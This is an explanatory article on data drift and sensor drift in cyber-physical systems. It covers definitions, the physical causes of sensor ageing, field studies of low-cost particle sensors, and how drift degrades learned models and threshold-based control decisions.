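# Data drift and sensor drift in cyber-physical systems: how learned models degrade, how drift is detected, and who bears the errors

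## What are data drift and sensor drift?

In a cyber-physical system, software monitors or controls a physical process through sensors and, often, actuators (the valves, motors and switches that act on the process). Examples include water treatment plants, power grids, patient monitors and heated office buildings. In an office building, thermometers send temperature readings to a controller, which calculates how much heat the rooms need and adjusts a valve to let the right amount of hot water into the radiators.

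An older controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote, but a newer one may use a learned model, which is a function that a training program fits to past records. For the building, each record might pair an outdoor temperature reading with the heat used to hold the rooms at 21 °C over the following hour. The reading is the model's input, x. The heat is the correct answer, or label, y, which a heat meter supplies an hour after the reading.

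Such a model reflects the building, the weather and the thermometer as they were when the records were made, but all three change. Drift is any lasting change of this kind, and it can make a model worse even if nobody alters the model.

### Which part of the distribution moves

The usual definitions start from the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of an input with a correct answer. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift between two times, t0 and t1, as any difference between the joint distributions at those times:

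P_t0(x, y) ≠ P_t1(x, y) for some x

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the distribution of correct answers for a given input, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs for a given answer. The kinds of drift differ in which factor changes.

Data drift is a change in P(x). For example, a mild winter brings more readings of 10 °C and fewer of −5 °C. If the heat demand at each reading stays the same, so that P(y | x) is unchanged, the drift is called covariate shift. Covariate shift does not harm a model that has learned the right relation at every temperature. But few models have, and one trained on winters between −5 °C and 10 °C can only extrapolate through a week at −20 °C, even though the building has not changed.

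Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). For example, after the owner fits better windows, a reading of 5 °C goes with a smaller heat demand. If the weather is the same as before, the temperature readings alone don't show the change, and someone has to check the heat meter to find it.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. It suits problems where the label causes the input, as a fault causes a symptom. Suppose a certain vibration occurs in 90% of faulty boilers and 5% of healthy ones. If 1% of boilers are faulty, a vibrating boiler has about a 15% chance of being faulty. If the stock ages until 10% are faulty and the vibration rates stay the same, the chance rises to about 67%. Label shift therefore usually changes P(y | x) as well.

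The meanings of "data drift" and "concept drift" vary from paper to paper, as *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) notes, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) includes tables of synonyms to clarify the terms. Many authors use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in P(x) "virtual drift", a term for which Gama and colleagues found several incompatible meanings in earlier papers. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, uses "data drift" only for cases where the underlying behaviours persist but their frequencies change. Other writers use it for any shift between the training data and later data.

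Here, data drift means any change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs, whatever the cause. Concept drift means a change in P(y | x). A single event can cause both.

### The measurement model

A thermometer does not deliver the outdoor temperature itself. The simplest useful description of what it delivers is

x = a·z + b + noise

where z is the true quantity, a is the gain (the factor that multiplies the true value), b is the offset (the constant added to it), and the noise is a random error that averages out to zero. A perfect thermometer has a gain of 1 and an offset of 0.

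Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not all those who drift are lost*, use this form for electrochemical sensors that measure dissolved oxygen in water. Their x is an electrical signal in millivolts, and they call b the baseline and a the sensitivity. A technician calibrates the sensor by exposing it to known oxygen levels, and two levels are generally enough to determine a straight line. Software can then estimate the oxygen level from later signals using z ≈ (x − b)/a. Sensor drift is a change in a and b over time, as the sensor ages or fouls. The software keeps using the old values until someone recalibrates the sensor.

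Metrologists define instrumental drift narrowly. The international vocabulary maintained by the JCGM, a joint committee of measurement bodies, requires a change in the properties of the instrument itself. Its *instrumental drift* entry excludes changes in the quantity being measured and in any recognized "influence quantity", such as a temperature that disturbs a humidity reading. Hurst and colleagues treat that last case separately, as environmental drift. By contrast, Zheng and Paiva (2021), in *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, count temperature and humidity among the causes of sensor drift. The narrower definition is useful in practice because a humidity sensor that misreads on hot days may need only a temperature correction, whereas a worn one needs recalibration or replacement.

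Now let the offset alone change, from b to b + Δ, while the weather and the building stay as they were. Every new reading equals the reading the unchanged sensor would have given, plus Δ. The joint distribution therefore slides sideways:

P_new(x, y) = P_old(x − Δ, y)

Adding up over all values of y gives the distribution of the inputs, and dividing the joint distribution by it gives the relation between input and answer:

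P_new(x) = P_old(x − Δ)

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x − Δ)

Both have changed. With an offset of +2 °C, a reading of 5 °C comes from air that is really at about 3 °C, and it goes with the heat demand of a 3 °C hour. The second change disappears if y has nothing to do with the reading, but then the sensor had no business in the model. P(y) is the same as before, as is the relation between heat demand and the true temperature. (This holds only until the controller acts on the false readings and disturbs the rooms, which is a later matter.)

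So sensor drift is data drift and usually concept drift too, because it changes P(y | x) as well as the distribution of inputs. Amos Storkey's opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) describes the general form, which he calls "domain shift". A true quantity x0 determines the answer but is not observed directly, and the map x = f(x0) from the true quantity to the recorded one changes while P(y | x0) does not. Storkey's examples include prices under inflation and photographs from cameras with different brightness curves. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, call much the same thing "measurement shift" and point to medical imaging models that fail at hospitals with different scanners. They argue that since the underlying state still determines the answer in the same way, a repair can aim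 to restore the old inputs and leave the rest of the model alone.

Applied papers classify sensor drift in different ways. *What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on very small devices, places sensor calibration under concept drift and finds no other real-world application in that category. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026), which deals with ageing and misaligned particle detectors, treats the task as matching two distributions. Zheng and Paiva see sensor drift as related to concept drift but think the standard methods for concept drift are poorly suited to it, because those methods rely on getting correct answers soon after each prediction, and a sensor in the field seldom gets any after its first calibration.

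### The same readings, three explanations

*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) uses a small example to partly answer how much we can learn from sensor readings alone. In the example, a cheap air sensor measures a pollutant whose true concentration, on a standardized scale, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The sensor adds noise of variance 1, so its readings have mean 0 and variance 2, and the best estimate of the concentration from a reading r is r/2. Later, the readings have mean 2 and variance 2.

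One explanation is that the sensor is stable and the air is dirtier, so the mean concentration is 2 and the best estimate from a reading r is r/2 + 1. Another is covariate shift, in which the relation from reading to concentration stays the same, so the mean concentration is 1 and the best estimate remains r/2. The family of shifts that Choi considers also includes a sensor offset of 2 with no change in the air, which makes the mean concentration 0 and the best estimate r/2 − 1. All three explanations fit the new readings perfectly, so choosing among them requires outside knowledge, such as measurements from a reference instrument or a good reason to trust the sensor.

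In the first explanation, the best estimate for a given reading changed even though the sensor was working properly. When a sensor is noisy, a sensible estimate leans towards common values, and the common values have changed. A change in the world can therefore alter P(y | x) even when the instrument is sound and the physics is the same. The effect shrinks as the noise does, and is probably negligible for a decent outdoor thermometer, but it may not be for cheap gas sensors.

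Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, generalize the point by describing a system as a set of variables, each of which depends on its direct causes through some function. They classify drift by which part changed: an outside influence, the function behind an intermediate variable, the function behind the answer, a hidden common cause, or the list of causes. Different changes can have similar effects on P(x, y). In one of their examples, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as before at each level of severity. Under their scheme, a drifting thermometer is a change in the function that determines the reading.

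### How drift unfolds over time

Gama and colleagues distinguish four time patterns, and two of their examples come from sensors.

- **Sudden drift** switches from one state to another at once. A technician at a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration.
- **Incremental drift** passes through many intermediate states. A sensor slowly wears and becomes a little less accurate each month.
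- **Gradual drift** alternates between the old state and the new one, with the new one increasingly common. A plant changes its supplier of raw material and for some weeks runs on mixed stock, one batch old and the next batch new.
- **Recurring drift** brings back a state that has occurred before. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport use, which differs between the working week and the weekend. A heating season is another.

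The term "gradual drift" causes confusion because some papers use it for drift that alternates between the old and new states, while in everyday speech it describes a slowly wearing sensor. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses the everyday meaning, defining drift as gradual if the distribution moves less than a set limit within a given period. It reserves "incremental" for drift that moves further from the old state and closer to the new one at every step, and classifies alternating drift separately as "probabilistic". A reader comparing two papers on "gradual drift" should check which kind the experimenters simulated.

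Sensor drift is mostly incremental, though Zheng and Paiva also allow for abrupt changes. Field data often mix these patterns. For example, the wireless link records in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment* contain changes in signal strength that are abrupt or gradual, lasting or temporary, and one-time or recurring.

### Causes of data drift outside the sensor

Seasons are the most predictable cause of data drift. A model trained on data from January to March has no summer conditions in its training data. Training on a full year of data solves only part of the problem, because years differ. Using a public air-quality dataset, Choi applied prediction intervals built on spring data to autumn, and intervals built on one year's data to the next. In both cases, the intervals contained the true concentration substantially less often than they should have, even with a correction for the shift.

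As equipment wears, a building can need more fuel at the same outdoor temperature because limescale has built up in the boiler, a pump has weakened or a door seal has perished. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) lists ageing equipment alongside changed process settings, variable materials and new operating regimes. (A digital twin is a computer model that is kept up to date with live data from a physical machine.) A new operating regime might be a tenant starting a night shift, or a factory line running at a pressure that nobody used during training. In the factory, the inputs may be unlike anything in the records even if the pressure gauge is working perfectly.

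Software updates are easy to overlook as a cause of drift because the hardware doesn't change. If new firmware reports a ten-minute average where the old firmware reported the latest value, short peaks suddenly disappear from the model's inputs. An update that switches the units from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both gain and offset, and would affect the inputs in the same way as a badly miscalibrated sensor.

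Some drift comes from variables that nobody records. The building's model uses outdoor temperature but not the number of people inside, who give off heat. That number varies with the day and the employer's policy on home working. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a paper on power-grid monitoring, lists such omitted characteristics as a cause of drift, along with seasonal change and environmental influences. Adding the missing variable to the model can make an unexplained change in the relation between inputs and output show up as a change in the inputs instead.

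### What drift is not

The same power-grid paper also lists noise as a cause of drift. Gama and colleagues exclude it, which is more useful because noise scatters readings around a value, so averaging reduces it but leaves an offset unchanged. If a thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. If it also has an offset of 1 °C, the average is still wrong by about 1 °C. A single wild reading is an outlier, and adapting a model to it is a mistake. In practice, it takes time to tell drift from noise or outliers, since the first few readings after a real change look much like either.

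Drift differs from outright failure in degree. Hurst and colleagues class drift as a sensor malfunction, but a drifting sensor still responds to what it measures, and its readings are still usable with the right a and b. A thermometer stuck at 18 °C has, in effect, a gain of zero, so no recalibration can recover the temperature from its readings. A dead sensor that sends nothing, or sends −273 °C, is easier to notice than one stuck at a plausible value.

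A deliberate attack can produce the same readings as drift. Someone with access to a building's network could add 0.1 °C a week to the outdoor temperature reading, and the record would match that of an ageing thermometer. Unlike a failing sensor, an attacker can choose the timing and size of the offset for effect, or falsify several sensors consistently so that they still agree. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* gives the common advice that learning systems for power grids should detect drift and prioritize recent data that conflict with old assumptions. That is reasonable when the grid has changed, but if a patient attacker has supplied the recent data, the system would prioritize false readings.

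## Why do sensors drift, and how quickly?

Every sensor relies on a material part, such as a heated film, a laser, a spring or a membrane, to turn a physical quantity into an electrical signal. The sensor's gain and offset depend on the condition of that part, so they change as it wears, gets dirty or reacts with its surroundings. Some kinds of sensor drift much faster than others, and cleaning reverses the drift in only some of them.

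### Gas sensors and particle counters

A metal-oxide gas sensor contains a thin film, often of tin dioxide, and a heater that keeps it at several hundred degrees. Oxygen from the air settles on the hot film and captures electrons from it, which raises the film's electrical resistance. Gases such as alcohol vapour react with that oxygen and free the electrons, so the resistance falls, and the electronics detect the gas by measuring that fall.

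The resistance also depends on the oxygen inside the film. At working temperature, oxygen ions migrate and vacancies (gaps in the crystal where an oxygen atom is missing) slowly diffuse, so the resistance in clean air changes over months or years. In *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose*, Kiselev, Sysoev and colleagues (2018) link the slow drift of their sensors to these movements.

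Poisoning is a separate problem, in which some gases leave reaction products that stay on the film and block part of its surface. Silicone vapour, which can leave a layer of silica, is a well-known example. Kiselev and colleagues consider poisoning a minor worry for thin films at high temperature, because the heat drives off most residues. But poisoning is harder to predict than ageing, because it depends on what is in the air.

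In a low-cost particle sensor, a fan draws air past a laser and a detector measures the light that particles scatter. The firmware uses this measurement to estimate the concentration of PM2.5 (particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres) in micrograms per cubic metre. Dust on the optics, a dimmer laser or a slower fan changes the reading even when the air is the same.

Cobwebs can also distort a sensor's readings. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Assessment of Low-Cost PM Sensors under High Humidity*, ran three identical sensors side by side through a Delhi winter, and cobwebs grew in the air path of one. Its readings averaged 140 µg/m³, while the other two averaged 215 and 222. The reference instrument averaged 137, so the blocked sensor looked the most accurate. Low-cost particle sensors tend to read high before correction, and the cobwebs happened to cancel that error on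 average. Hour by hour, however, the blocked sensor followed the reference much less closely than the others did.

### Inertial sensors, cameras and glucose monitors

The accelerometer in a phone or drone contains a tiny mass on silicon springs. Acceleration displaces the mass, and a circuit measures the displacement. Temperature changes and stress in the packaging displace it slightly too, so a stationary accelerometer gives a small non-zero reading. Engineers call this reading the bias, and it is the offset b of the measurement model. A navigation system adds up acceleration over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get position, so a constant bias produces an error that grows with the square of the time t:

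position error = ½ · b · t²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. People often call this growth "drift" too, although the sensor itself may not have changed. In practice the bias also changes with temperature and age, so a calibration at switch-on doesn't stay accurate for long.

A lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. Dirt on its window weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so a window that transmits 80% of the light leaves at most 64% of the usual signal. The timing remains correct for objects the lidar still detects, but it stops detecting distant and dark ones. Dirt on a camera lens blurs or hides the same part of every image. An offset and a gain describe neither case well, because some of the information is missing. A passing lorry can dirty a sensor in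 a second and the next rain can clean it, but scratches and yellowed plastic remain.

A continuous glucose monitor has a thin electrode under the skin, coated with an enzyme that reacts with glucose. The reaction produces a current that depends on how much glucose reaches the enzyme. The immune system treats the electrode as a foreign body and gradually encloses it in fibrous tissue. *Cross-Linkable Polymer-Based Multi-layers for Protecting Electrochemical Glucose Biosensors* explains that this tissue hinders diffusion and lowers the sensor's sensitivity, or gain. *Matrix materials as functional enablers in metabolite sensing* lists swelling of the sensor's coatings and breakdown of the enzyme as further causes of drift. For portable chemical sensors in general, *Portable Sensing Systems in Biological and Chemical Analyses* also lists reagents that run out and unstable reference electrodes.

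Software can correct the predictable part of the decline, but the body's reaction is less predictable. In a pilot study that *Matrix materials* describes, sensitivity varied between sensors by 4.7% in the laboratory and 8.3% in the body. Those figures measure the spread between sensors, not how fast any one of them drifts. Laboratory tests can also exaggerate fouling. *Challenges of Wearable Biosensors and Ways to Overcome Them* notes that many of these tests use bare electrodes, where the effect can be greatest, while commercial monitors have protective membranes.

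### Particle sensors in the field

Drift in real use is hard to measure because somebody has to keep a trusted instrument beside the sensor for years. Some of the thousands of low-cost particle sensors that PurpleAir has sold to the public happen to stand next to government monitors, which gives researchers an unusually good opportunity to measure drift. In *An analysis of degradation in low-cost particulate matter sensors*, deSouza, Barkjohn and colleagues (2023) studied 11,932 PurpleAir sensors in the United States, with records from January 2017 to July 2021.

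They measured degradation in two ways. Each sensor contains two identical particle counters, so the first measure was the share of hours in which their readings differed by more than 5 µg/m³ and by an unusually large percentage for that sensor. This share grew by 0.93 percentage points a year and reached about 4% after four years.

The second measure used 151 outdoor sensors within 50 metres of a government monitor. deSouza and colleagues corrected all the sensors' readings for humidity with the same equation, then tracked the remaining error as the sensors aged. On average, the error changed by −0.12 µg/m³ a year, so older sensors read slightly lower. This is small compared with the typical error of a corrected hourly reading, 6.6 µg/m³, and deSouza and colleagues think it matters little in practice. These figures are averages, however, and drift differed greatly between climates.

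| Climate (outdoor sensors) | Change per year in hours of disagreement (percentage points) | Change per year in error (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.06 | −0.12 |
| Hot and dry | +2.09 | +0.08 |
| Hot and humid | +0.34 | −0.92 |
| Mixed, humid | +0.54 | −0.28 |
| Mixed, dry | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| Marine | +0.41 | −0.13 |
| Cold | +0.74 | −0.27 |

Disagreement between the two counters grew fastest in hot, dry places, while error grew fastest in hot, humid places. deSouza and colleagues suggest that dust explains the growth in disagreement, since it can slow a fan or coat the optics of one counter more than the other, and that humidity explains the growth in error, since it can damage the electronics. If humidity degrades both counters in the same way, their readings will still match as both become less accurate.

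The figure of −0.92 is less certain than its confidence interval (−1.10 to −0.75) implies. The 88 government monitors in the comparison included only one in Florida and one in Texas, so the estimate for hot, humid places probably comes from very few sites. In a separate count, permanent degradation was also more common in hot, humid places, though the numbers were again small. It affected 11 of 281 sensors there (3.9%), compared with 2.0% of all sensors. A sensor counted as permanently degraded if, from some point on, its two counters disagreed in at least 40% of hours. Across all sensors, the share degraded had no clear relation to age.

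The error also seemed to grow faster after about 3.5 years. Few sensors in the data were that old, and fewer than 100 had run for over four years, so the size of the acceleration is unclear. Owners may have thrown away the worst sensors, in which case the true rate of decline is higher. This uncertainty matters more now that the network has aged. Chung and Rohr (2026), in *PurpleAir Sensor Deployment Trends and Uncertainties*, found that 59.2% of 17,474 public outdoor sensors in the United States had been on the network for more than three years.

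The evidence is mixed on whether dirty air makes sensors age faster. *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles* (Okorn, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a 2025 NASA workshop said most particle sensors show a bias after wildfires, possibly from clogging. But deSouza and colleagues found that sensors with more exposure to heavy pollution did not drift faster when errors were scaled to the pollution level.

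In *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments* by Sylvester, Hauenstein and Shakya (2026), a newer PurpleAir model appears to decline much faster. The researchers placed five sensors that had spent 11.5 months outdoors in Philadelphia beside five new ones on a university roof for 11 days in the summer of 2025, along with a reference sampler, which collects particles on a filter for weighing. After correction, the new sensors read 0.67 µg/m³ too high on average and the old ones 1.19 µg/m³ too low. That is a difference of 1.86 µg/m³ after less than a year, about 15 times the average annual change that deSouza and colleagues found. R², which measures how closely the readings follow the reference on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for the new sensors and 0.57 for the old.

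Ageing may not account for all of this. The results for new sensors combine the five on the roof with 16 others that Sylvester and colleagues had tested for five days a year earlier, so the old and new groups partly measured different air. The five old sensors' readings also rose and fell together from hour to hour, with an average correlation of 0.995, so whatever weakened their match with the reference affected all five in much the same way. The cause may have been ageing under shared conditions, or something about those 11 days, such as a narrow range of pollution levels, which lowers R² even for a sound sensor.

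A fault in the sensors' built-in humidity gauge, whose readings are used in the correction, is a less likely cause. When Sylvester and colleagues used humidity from the airport weather station instead, the gap between old and new sensors grew to 2.3 µg/m³.

By contrast, Peck, Handy and colleagues (2023), in *Aerosol Measurement Degradation in Low-Cost Particle Sensors*, found only small changes in the AirU, a sensor from the University of Utah. They calibrated 24 units in a chamber, at particle levels from 0 to 250 µg/m³, before and after up to about six months of use in people's homes. The slope of the calibration line differed by 11–18% on average, with no statistically significant shift in one direction. The intercept changed by several hundred per cent, but a change that large can still be small in absolute terms when the intercept starts near zero. Peck and colleagues judged the absolute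 changes unlikely to affect the results. Longer use was not associated with larger changes.

Peck and colleagues also ran three new units beside a reference-grade instrument in a living room for 144 days. Between 81% and 96% of the readings, depending on the unit, came within 1 µg/m³ of the reference. The test was easy because they refitted the calibration every 30 days, which would remove most slow drift, and because the air was so clean (2.8 µg/m³ on average) that most readings were below the level the sensor can reliably quantify. The refitted slopes stayed fairly stable, which is better evidence that the sensors drifted little.

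Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team that included three members of the earlier one, got a different result in *Assessing the impact of real-world environmental factors*. They calibrated 19 sensors with the same type of particle counter before and after use in 11 homes. Longer use and higher humidity were both associated with significant changes in the calibration slope. The first AirU study is therefore not enough to conclude that time indoors does the sensors no harm.

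Still, shelter probably explains much of the contrast between the AirU and PurpleAir results. In the PurpleAir data, disagreement between paired counters grew by about one percentage point a year outdoors but did not grow indoors. Only 2 of 935 indoor sensors had degraded permanently, compared with 238 of 10,997 outdoor sensors. The test method may also matter. Peck and colleagues used the same laboratory particles for both calibrations, so a change in the result suggests that the instrument changed. The PurpleAir studies used outdoor air, where changes in the particles can also affect the results. Each of the three studies also tested a different generation of particle counter.

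### An electronic nose over nine years

An electronic nose uses software to recognize smells from the pattern of responses across many gas sensors. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Kiselev and colleagues kept one running on the same metal-oxide chip from 2008, and their record covers 2009 to 2017. The chip has 38 sensing segments and reaches 330 °C at its hottest edge. The segments' resistances in room air rose until the end of 2013 and then stayed roughly level. Kiselev and colleagues conclude that the hot metal-oxide film had reached equilibrium with its surroundings.

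A plateau is plausible for atoms rearranging themselves in a heated crystal, but dust collecting in a fan does not settle in the same way, so the plateau is a poor guide to how a particle counter will age. Even for metal-oxide sensors, the evidence comes from a single chip in a room whose door was open until January 2012 and mostly shut afterwards. The steady resistance in ordinary air also shows only that the baseline had settled, and the response to a given gas could still change. The nose did continue to distinguish lighter fuel from a felt pen without error, but those smells are very different, and the software kept learning from new examples throughout.

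### Telling ageing from weather

The Karlsruhe record showed clear yearly and daily cycles. In a separate 22-day experiment one autumn, Kiselev and colleagues saw the resistance of a segment climb in steps that coincided with changes in the weather. The climb was so steep that a straight line through the data would have suggested rapid drift. On the ninth day somebody opened a laboratory window, and the resistance jumped from 0.8 to about 1.25 megaohms.

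Particle sensors have a similar weakness. In damp air, many particles absorb water and swell, so they scatter more light and the sensor reports more mass. The effect disappears when the air dries, and metrologists would not count it as instrumental drift. But damp can also permanently damage a sensor by corroding its circuit board, so the same humid summer can cause both kinds of error. Temperature and the local mix of particles also change with the seasons. Tesařová, Šindelářová and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Field Performance of Sensirion SEN54 and SPS30 Low-Cost Particle Sensors*, found that their sensors performed much better in the cold season than in the warm one, when they persistently read low.

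It is easy to mistake such a cycle for ageing in a short test. Suppose a sensor's reading falls by 0.2 µg/m³ a year through ageing and is also 1 µg/m³ lower in summer than in winter. A technician who calibrates the sensor in January and checks it in July will find the reading 1.1 µg/m³ lower. Doubling that to get a yearly rate gives 2.2 µg/m³, eleven times the true rate. If the test runs from July to January instead, the reading rises by 0.9 µg/m³.

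One remedy is to compare readings from the same season in successive years. Another is to test old and new sensors together in the same air. Hossain, Delwar and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation and Calibration of Low-Cost PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors*, did something close to the second in Dhaka. They ran ten sensors beside a reference instrument in April 2022, put them in the field for five months, and brought them back in November. They had to exclude one of the ten in April because its paired counters disagreed too often. They excluded three in November, and suggested ageing or sporadic electrical faults as possible causes.

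November is in Dhaka's dry season, when pollution is several times higher. The exclusion rule allowed any gap of less than 5 µg/m³, which is easier to meet in clean air, so the season alone could have produced more failures. But the November test also included ten new sensors that had not been deployed in the field, and Hossain and colleagues reported excluding none of them. This makes ageing or damage in the field only slightly more likely, because if three of the twenty sensors had failed at random, all three would have been among the older ten about one time in ten. The sensor that failed in April was not among the November failures, so at least one of the faults seems to have been temporary.

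## How does drift lead to wrong predictions and control actions?

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a sensor develops an offset b after training and its input has weight w, the prediction changes by

w · (x + b) − w · x = w · b

Suppose the heated building needs 0.5 kW less heat for each extra degree outdoors, so the model's weight on outdoor temperature is −0.5 kW/°C. A thermometer that reads 2 °C too high lowers every prediction by 1 kW. The effect of a gain error depends on the temperature. A thermometer with a gain of 1.1 and no offset reads correctly at 0 °C but reads −22 °C when the air is at −20 °C, which makes the prediction 1 kW too high.

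When several sensors drift, their separate effects add up or partly cancel. If a model uses two sensors for nearly the same quantity, it can also have large weights that offset each other while the sensors agree. With two outdoor thermometers on the same wall, for example, weights of −3 and +2.5 give the same predictions as weights of −0.25 and −0.25 as long as the thermometers agree. If one thermometer then drifts by 1 °C, the model with small weights is off by 0.25 kW, while the other is off by 2.5 or 3 kW, depending on which thermometer drifts. Both models would score the same in tests on data from before the drift.

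### Nonlinear models

In a nonlinear model, the effect of an offset depends on where the reading falls. For a small change δ in the inputs, the usual first-order estimate is

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ

where the gradient, ∇f(x), lists how fast the output changes with each input at x. The gradient does the job of the weights, but only near x. The building needs no heat once it is 21 °C outdoors, so its demand curve falls by 0.5 kW per degree up to that point and is flat beyond it. At 20.5 °C the correct prediction is 0.25 kW. An offset of 2 °C takes the reading to 22.5 °C and the prediction to zero, an error of 0.25 kW, whereas the gradient gives an estimate of 1 kW.

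The estimate is useless for decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of cut-offs. A tree gives the same output for every reading between two neighboring cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and its output jumps at each cut-off.

How long an error lasts can also matter. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) compares models that predict solar power from weather forecasts, after adding artificial errors to the forecasts. For LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, the loss of accuracy depended on the size of the added errors and hardly at all on their persistence. GRU and PatchTST, two neural networks that process a sequence of time steps, were vulnerable to persistent errors, probably because sequence models can average out errors that come and go but not errors that persist. Sensor drift is very persistent, so testing a sequence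 model with purely random noise may understate its vulnerability to drift.

### A bound for a whole period of use

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, extends the gradient estimate from a single change to months or years of drift. The model is frozen, meaning that nobody retrains it, while its inputs X_t move with velocity Ẋ_t. Let r(t) be the model's average loss at time t, where the loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong prediction. The theorem limits how much r(t) varies over a period of length T:

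Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) · ∫₀ᵀ E‖J_f(X_t) Ẋ_t‖² dt

The Jacobian, J_f, extends the gradient to models with several outputs. E is an average over cases, and β limits how fast the loss can change relative to the output. The product J_f(X_t) Ẋ_t is the speed at which drift changes the model's output. Slow drift in a direction where the model is steep can change the output more than fast drift in a direction where it is flat.

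The proof uses Wirtinger's inequality, a standard result, to show that the loss cannot vary much over a period unless it changes quickly at some point in that period. The chain rule then relates the loss's rate of change to how fast the output changes. The proof therefore requires the loss to be regular enough for the chain rule to apply and the inputs to change continuously, which excludes sudden jumps such as those caused by replacing a sensor.

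The strongest assumption is that the loss changes at most β times as fast as the model's output. This can fail even under pure covariate shift, because the inputs may move to a region where the right answers are different or harder to predict, whatever the model does. Landers therefore proves a second bound with an extra term for this effect. Flattening the model does not generally reduce that term. The theorem does not cover concept drift.

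The same proof works for a sensor offset, with β as a limit on the slope of the loss, even though sensor drift usually changes P(y | x) and so seems to be excluded. An offset changes the reading but not the correct answer for each case, so the loss on a case can change only through the model's output.

For example, if the linear heating model starts out exact and the outdoor thermometer's offset grows steadily from 0 to 2 °C over a year, the absolute prediction error grows from 0 to 1 kW. With absolute error as the loss, β is 1 and the bound on the variance is 1/π², or about 0.101. The actual variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. The bound is fairly tight here, but it doesn't limit the level of error, since a model that is equally bad all year has a variance of zero.

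Landers used the theorem to design a training method that penalizes steepness along the directions in which the designer expects the inputs to drift. In a simulation with one stable and one drifting input, the penalty cut the variance of the loss from 0.00325 to 0.00024 on average. When the penalty pointed at right angles to the drift, most of the benefit disappeared.

Another simulation tested the assumption about the loss. When the chance of a positive answer was the same at every input, the penalty removed nearly all the variation. When that chance depended on the input, the simple bound failed in all 400 runs of the penalized model, while the bound with the extra term always held.

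The main test on real data used three years of readings from 16 metal-oxide gas sensors, divided into ten batches. Landers trained the models on the first two batches to identify five gases, chose the settings on the next three, and tested the frozen models on the last five.

| Penalty on steepness | Mean loss | Variance of loss between batches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.646 | 57.6% |
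| Along the expected drift only | 1.24 | 0.340 | 68.0% |
| Equal in all directions | 1.27 | 0.021 | 50.3% |
| Strong along the drift, slight elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.179 | 66.0% |

A model that gave each of the five gases equal probability would have a loss of about 1.61. The model without a penalty had a higher loss, even though it identified the right gas more than half the time, so it must have assigned very high probability to many of its wrong answers. The equal penalty produced the steadiest but least accurate model. Penalties along randomly chosen directions barely helped, with a mean loss of 2.12, which is good evidence that the direction of the penalty matters for these sensors.

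The other field results are weaker. On air-quality readings from an Italian city, the penalty lowered the mean squared error only from 0.449 to 0.445 when Landers estimated the drift directions from earlier data, and it reduced the variance in only four of ten runs. For electricity use in Tetouan, the penalty helped much more, but so did a penalty along random directions. The evidence for directional smoothing on real sensors therefore comes mainly from one gas-sensor array, which had labelled exposures at known concentrations that few sensors in the field have.

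### Near a threshold

Many systems compare a reading or prediction with a threshold to decide whether to act. An offset in that value changes the decision only when the true value is close to the threshold.

Suppose a frost-protection pump starts when the outdoor reading falls below 0 °C, and the thermometer reads 1 °C too high. At −10 °C the pump runs, as it should, and at 5 °C it stays off, as it should. Between −1 °C and 0 °C it stays off when it should run. If 4% of winter hours fall in that range, the pump is wrong in 4% of all hours but in every hour within that one degree. For a small offset b, the share of wrong actions is roughly

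p(θ) · |b|

where θ is the threshold and p(θ) is the probability density of the true value there. With a learned model, the action flips when drift pushes the output across the threshold, so a case that sat close to the threshold needs only a small push.

Wrong control actions do not always do much harm. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones in a group of buildings over 30 days. A controller boosted the ventilation whenever carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. When it used noisy, drifting readings, 2.59% of its decisions differed from those of a controller that had the true values, split almost evenly between needless boosts and missed ones. With eight times as much drift, the figure was 7.00%. Yet air quality, energy use and comfort stayed almost the same.

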